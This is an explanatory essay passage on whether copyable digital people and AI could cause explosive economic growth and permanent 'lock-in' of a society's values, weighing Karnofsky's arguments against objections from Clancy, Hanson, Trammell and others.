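Besiroglu thinks this makes bottlenecks too rigid, because doing far more of the automated tasks can partly make up for the rest. In their paper, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if humans still do a fraction f of tasks and machines do unlimited amounts of the others, output rises by a factor of f^((1−ρ)/ρ), where ρ is negative. The further ρ is below zero, the less one task can make up for another. If humans keep a tenth of the tasks and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold. If they keep a quarter and ρ is −2, it rises eightfold. Clancy's example is the extreme case in which nothing makes up for a missing task, so automating half the tasks only doubles the pace.

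Even the eightfold rise would average more than 30% a year if it happened in under eight years. The growth rate therefore depends heavily on how long automation takes, and Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow it. Crops and diseases take time to develop, professions require licences, and some audiences want a human performer. Besiroglu replies that researchers could run many slow experiments at once, for example by launching dozens of rocket designs together instead of one a year. Clancy finds such replies speculative, and says the bottlenecks matter because of their combined effect, since no single one would be decisive.

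Clancy also points out that US income per head kept growing at about 2% a year while machines replaced dockworkers, assembly workers and human calculators. Besiroglu answers that none of those machines could do everything a worker can. This is a good answer, and an even better one for digital people, but replacing workers wouldn't make crops grow faster. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's growth rate for at least a decade. Clancy put the chance of this at 10–20% if AI can do most or all human tasks, while Besiroglu put it at 65%.

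### What the historical record shows

If the loop drove growth before birth rates fell, economic history should show growth accelerating. David Roodman found roughly this pattern in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a report for Open Philanthropy that estimates world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The early figures are rough. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population histories are widely used, jokingly admitted that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

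Other researchers see separate periods of growth, with sudden changes at the start of farming and at the Industrial Revolution. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* considers what this would mean for Karnofsky's argument. Hanson took this view in a 2000 paper and still concluded that the economy could enter a new period within a century, doubling every two weeks or less. Karnofsky says his conclusions would still hold if this view is right, but with weaker support. He also concedes that there is no strong reason for growth periods to follow a regular pattern, and Hanson had very few past transitions to extrapolate from.

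The critic who raised the problem of harder ideas also argued that growth may already have peaked. World output grew about 6% a year around 1965, but only about 3% a year after it had doubled three more times. Earlier in history, growth had sped up over three doublings. Karnofsky agrees that the slowdown is important and attributes it to falling birth rates. But if the loop has been broken for generations, recent history can't show that it would work again. Karnofsky said he would put the chance of an explosion this century at perhaps 5–10% based on economic trends alone. His separate analysis of AI raises his estimate above 50%.

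### Newer models of growth

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth from AI, including regulation, fixed inputs, slow automation and a preference for human-made goods. They judged each one unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it. Together, the nine could still be likely to prevent it, but Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the obstacles are related, because intelligence powerful enough to overcome one can probably overcome others. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work.

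In one of their calculations, cheap workers are enough for explosive growth, without any new ideas. At 2023 prices, enough computing to match a human brain cost about $15,000 if the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, Carlsmith's best guess. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could then grow explosively. If the brain performs 10^16, a worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that way. Karnofsky's uploads could be far more expensive. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost of a worker who needed 10^22 operations per second would take almost sixty years to fall to $15,000. This somewhat supports Long's view that other kinds of AI would do the work.

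Later models add more realistic obstacles. *GATE* (2025) includes fixed inputs and tasks that depend on one another, but it treats that dependence as constant over time and leaves out rules against automating particular jobs. RAND simulated the years 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth, which would be extraordinary by modern standards but far from explosive.

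Phil Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that adding researchers, as copying minds would do, helps only as far as someone can divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles output, a second research team adds nothing if it makes the same discovery as the first. Even an unlimited number of engineers could not double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test each improvement before designing the next.

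If ways of dividing up research improve as fast as the number of researchers grows, Trammell expects the usual explosion. If they improve more slowly but still outpace technology in general, the explosion comes later. If they improve even more slowly, growth may become faster without continuing to accelerate. Nobody has measured which case is realistic. In the formula above, λ is constant, so a millionfold increase in researchers always helps by the same factor, but Trammell argues that λ would eventually fall.

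Another problem is that copies of one person tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Karnofsky's copies of Doudna specialise in different fields, which would help, but they would all start with her habits of thought. An economy of digital people would do better with copies of many different people.

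*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two conditions for AI research to keep accelerating once AI does all of it. Each doubling of cumulative research effort must at least double the efficiency with which AIs run, and capability must meet a similar condition. Greater efficiency acts like population growth because more AI researchers can run on the same chips. If research effort improves either efficiency or capability too little, growth eventually slows.

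### Evidence from AI agents

AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, are the closest existing thing to copyable workers. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that AI could already do, with a plausible range of 400,000 to 300 million. Epoch thought this was too few for explosive growth, even if they could fully replace humans, because the world's workforce was about a hundred times larger.

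Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. If capacity kept growing at that pace, it would increase a hundredfold in about three years. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has been doubling every nine months, although the critic who argued with Karnofsky in 2021 had expected slowing progress in hardware to prevent a computer-driven economic explosion.

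Agents have also begun to contribute ideas. In August 2026, a quarter of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

Growth statistics show much less. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, US growth figures have been about 0.3 percentage points too low because they miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country. Epoch thinks the gap could reach 2 points by 2028. Even that correction would leave growth far below 30%, so faulty statistics can't explain the absence of an explosion in output or productivity. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking doubled to 1.4% of US output by early 2026. This also counts towards growth, but it is spending to run agents rather than the agents' output.

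One possible explanation is that organizations are slow to change. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu said that earlier automation brought modest benefits and needed many expensive changes across the economy at once. He expected AI that could do everything a human can to need fewer. Today's agents can't do that, so companies may still have to reorganize around them. Digital people would have the full range of human skills by definition, and they could found companies instead of waiting for old ones to adapt. Those companies would still need permits, suppliers and customers, and as long as they depended on biological humans for these, they could move only as fast as those humans did.

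## Whether digital societies could fix their values for good

Later generations have usually undone or outgrown what earlier ones did, but Karnofsky suspects that this could stop in a digital society. He uses "lock-in" to mean that key features of a society, such as who holds power or which religion dominates, stay fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. The opposite is "dynamism", where these features change over decades, centuries or millennia. He finds lock-in frightening by default, though he grants that a society might lock in something good, such as human rights.

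He gave this only a short passage in his July 2021 post on digital people. In a follow-up that November, Karnofsky called the passage "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no technical report supported it, only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Together, the two posts contain an argument with four premises:

1. Technology could remove five causes of social change: death, the turnover of generations, rulers' limited control, natural events and the wish to improve things.
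2. Digital societies could detect and reverse whatever changes still occurred.
3. Attacks from outside, which technology does not obviously prevent, may cease for other reasons.
4. Sooner or later, somebody with the power to lock a society in will choose to do it.

### Why no ruler has managed it

Many emperors and dictators must have wanted things to stay as they were. They failed partly because they died, and a lot changes when power passes to an heir. Digital people would not have to die. Karnofsky argues that, with enough productivity, they could also soon fill any area to the limit of its resources. After that, there might be no new generation to bring in new values.

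Past rulers couldn't see or control most of what went on in their countries. Whoever ran the server for a virtual environment could watch everything in it, and could make copies of themselves to help. Bad weather and shortages would hardly matter to people who needed little except computers and power. Finally, societies change because most governments today want to make life better. Karnofsky expects improvement to slow eventually, and a government that saw little left to gain might prefer to keep what it had.

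Ending death would not stop people from changing their minds, however. Robin Hanson notes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias, 2022) that firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly, as do individuals' values within one lifetime. A ruler's copies might also be unreliable helpers, because they would start with the ruler's ambition as well as the ruler's opinions, and each would remember being in charge. Ending death and disorder might therefore slow changes in values, but keeping values fixed would require some way of reversing those changes.

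### Undoing change

Computers can protect data by keeping several copies and comparing them. Suppose a government stores its constitution in three places, and each copy has a 0.001 chance of going wrong in a year, independently of the others. If one copy differs, the other two outvote it and overwrite it. The vote fails only if at least two copies go wrong in the same year, which has a probability of:

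3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

That is about three in a million, which would still mean roughly 3,000 failures over a billion years. But with nine copies, five would have to go wrong in the same year, and the chance of any failure in a billion years would be about 1 in 8,000.

Random faults are therefore no great obstacle. But if all nine copies run the same software, a single bug or intruder can corrupt them all. If the chance of that were one in a million each year, it would happen about a thousand times in a billion years, and a hundred copies would be no safer than nine. Voting also cannot protect a constitution from the person entitled to amend it. If the ruler changes their mind and gives a valid order, every copy will correctly record the new version. The ruler could give up the power to amend, but then nobody could correct a mistake in the original design.

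Karnofsky also imagines a more drastic case, in which the government of a community of digital people turns authoritarian and repeals their rights. Its leader reprograms the environment so that any attempt to change who is in power either fails or resets everything, including the people, to an earlier state. If the leader lives there too, a reset could even undo the leader's own change of heart.

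A program would first have to recognise the forbidden change. Comparing two files is easy, but deciding whether a religion has become dominant or a minister has quietly taken over from the leader takes judgement, which an AI might supply. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to perfectly preserve detailed statements of many different values. Institutions built on AGI could then pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The AI's own values would also have to stay fixed, but Hanson doubts that AIs will keep their values in a separate part that never changes.

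A society reset to an earlier state, in the same surroundings, would probably head towards the same crisis again. Its people might live through the same fifty years over and over without knowing it.

### What control would cost

Hanson's main objection, published in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* on Overcoming Bias the same day as Karnofsky's July post, is that all this would be too expensive. He compares Karnofsky's virtual worlds to an afterlife, where nothing the inhabitants do keeps the place running. In an economy of uploads, they would do nearly all the work, including building the computers, cooling them and writing the software. Most would have to work most of the time just to survive. Anyone who paid for a huge population to act out a frozen story would fall behind societies whose people worked.

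Resetting a working population would be ruinous too, since workers restored from old backups would know only the tools and organisations that existed when the backups were made. Spies and censorship also cost money, and Hanson thinks these costs have made many totalitarian governments lose to outside rivals.

A commenter on the post, evidently Karnofsky, replied that the full reset was an extreme case. A government could reset people's minds but keep useful information, such as research results. The workers would still have to learn what had changed. If they needed five years of retraining for every hundred years of work between resets, the society would lose about 5% of its working time. Whether it could sustain that loss would depend on how much competition it faced. Hanson expects technological change to almost stop eventually, which would shorten the retraining, but he thinks working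 practices and relations with outsiders would keep changing.

Hanson also concedes that a world government could keep devoting absurd amounts of resources to control, because it has no outside competitors. So could a state that needs far fewer resources to defend itself than others need to attack it, since it has little to fear from them. Hanson says he worries about both, and he thinks uploads would make a world government more likely because most of them would live crammed into one or a few big cities. His disagreement with Karnofsky is therefore mostly about whether competition would last.

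### How competition could end

Karnofsky agrees that technology alone wouldn't stop societies from attacking each other, but he suggests some developments that might. Whoever first automated science with AI might turn a head start of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries' lead, and take control of the Earth. The major powers might foresee this and agree to divide up the galaxy. Or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. The size of that lead depends on explosive growth, so a head start would matter much less if slow experiments and permits held growth back, as Matt Clancy expects.

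Digital people could spread through space more easily than biological humans. The galaxy has plenty of the raw materials, energy and room their computers would need, and a rapidly growing population might have to leave the solar system to find enough. In the Cold Takes series, Karnofsky roughly estimates that filling the galaxy at the speed of a fast existing spacecraft would take 1.4 billion years, though he thinks this is probably a massive overestimate. Whoever organised the expansion might decide who governed each settlement and by what values, so a choice made on Earth could determine how people lived around billions of stars.

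Distance would also protect a locked-in society, whose server might be light-years from anybody who wanted to destroy or hack it. Attackers ten light-years away would need more than ten years to arrive. Defenders who ran at a thousand times normal speed would have over 10,000 years of their own time to prepare, although the attackers could run just as fast. But a central government couldn't supervise a settlement whose reports arrived ten years late, so it would have to fix the settlement's values before launch and rely on error correction to preserve them.

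An isolated settlement could lock in its values without conquering anyone. This would be harder on Earth. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, a regime would first have to dominate a substantial part of the world and then entrench itself, which involves several unlikely steps.

A country or company could also become dominant without war. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes how one that gained access to resources in space could outgrow its rivals, with, for example, a billion times as much energy as sunlight brings to the Earth. The essay gives this as one reason to delay large-scale settlement beyond Earth and restrict resource grabs there.

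Hanson adds, in the 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, that even a power ruling all of Earth's civilisation would face competition from expanding aliens in roughly a billion years. If he is right, nothing will stay locked in for ever, though a tyranny lasting a billion years would be almost as alarming as a permanent one.

### Whether anyone would choose it

Karnofsky argues that even if a government chooses not to lock its society in, the society could still be locked in later, because an open society keeps getting chances to change its mind and a few years under a government that favours lock-in could make it permanent. If an open society had a 1% chance each century of locking itself in, and could never reverse it, the chance of lock-in would be about 63% within 100 centuries (1 − 0.99^100) and over 99% within 500. Digital people running a thousand times faster than we do would live through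 100 centuries in ten of our years.

This calculation assumes that the risk never falls. If free institutions grew stronger and the risk halved every century, the total risk would stay below 2%. The calculation also assumes that only lock-in can be permanent. Suppose a society also had a 1% chance each century of making its openness permanent. After 100 centuries, it would have about a 43% chance of lock-in, a 43% chance of permanent openness and a 13% chance of neither. In the long run, the chance of lock-in would approach 50%. If the chance of permanent openness were 3% per century, the chance of lock-in would approach only 25%.

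Keeping a society permanently open to change is also a kind of lock-in. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the "lock-in paradox", because a society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Karnofsky's own example of a good use of error correction is a society in which no dictator can ever gain power. That society would rely on the same error correction as a dictator's, and Karnofsky's argument does not show that dictators would use it first.

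### Three possible futures

In his November follow-up, Karnofsky sorts the possibilities into three kinds:

- Full discretionary lock-in: governments can fix whatever features of their societies they choose, indefinitely.
- Predictable competitive dynamics: societies go on competing, and the most ambitious, productive and aggressive beings come to fill most of the galaxy.
- True dynamism: the future stays free and unpredictable, perhaps because people deliberately protect diversity and even some randomness.

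Karnofsky answers Hanson by arguing that endless competition would itself be predictable. If competition never ends and nearly everyone must work nearly all the time to survive, then we already know something important about life billions of years from now. Hanson's 2022 post partly supports this. He says MacAskill mixes up two ways values might stop changing. An immortal power could impose its values on everyone, or competition in a stable universe could make the "fittest" values the most common.

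Hanson guesses that values would converge much faster if central powers regulated competition. He therefore sees a danger in MacAskill's proposal for a "long reflection", in which humanity might debate for centuries before spreading across the stars. True dynamism carries a similar risk if preserving diversity requires an enforcer, because an authority strong enough to preserve it across many societies could also impose something else on them.

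Even if the future is predictable, people today may not be able to affect it. Competition might, for example, produce hard-working, aggressive beings whatever anyone does this century. Karnofsky's argument depends on the further claim that events this century will determine which of the three futures comes about, or in what mixture. He offers this claim as a hypothesis and says he is far from confident in his thinking here.

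### Whether the century would still matter

Karnofsky argues that this could be the most important century even without lock-in, because it would be the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very different. He considers lock-in a less important weak point in his argument than possible bottlenecks in automation.

One critic objects that the phrase "most important century" is too vague to test, because Karnofsky never explains how to compare the importance of two centuries. Karnofsky sees a 15–30% chance that this century is the most important "in one sense or another", which leaves open what would count against the claim. He also says he cares more about drawing attention to a neglected issue than about whether the title is true, which makes the title even harder to refute.

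This is a fair criticism of the title. In the Cold Takes series, Karnofsky says that expecting galactic expansion to take 100,000 years is the same as his own view "in the scheme of things". But 100,000 years contain a thousand centuries, so the comparison can support the claim that we live in an unusual era without showing that this century is special. He concedes that the slower forecast is less urgent for people alive now. The objection is weaker against his more specific claims. People in 2100 could check whether biological humans were still the main force in events, and readers can judge the arguments about copying, growth and lock-in without ranking centuries.

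MacAskill has since defended a more modest claim than lock-in. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues that several events that are fairly likely to happen within our lifetimes would have extremely persistent effects, in a predictable direction, on how good the future is. These events include institutions enforced by AGI, a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space and the first immortal beings. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the threat of lock-in, still uses "lock-in" for anything that stays stable for centuries or longer, but says that "persistent path dependence" may be more precise.

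MacAskill says in his Forethought summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, that he is not very confident such events will occur. But his claim requires much less than Karnofsky's. A founding law that made tyranny slightly less likely in every settlement would matter for as long as its influence lasted, even if everything else kept changing.
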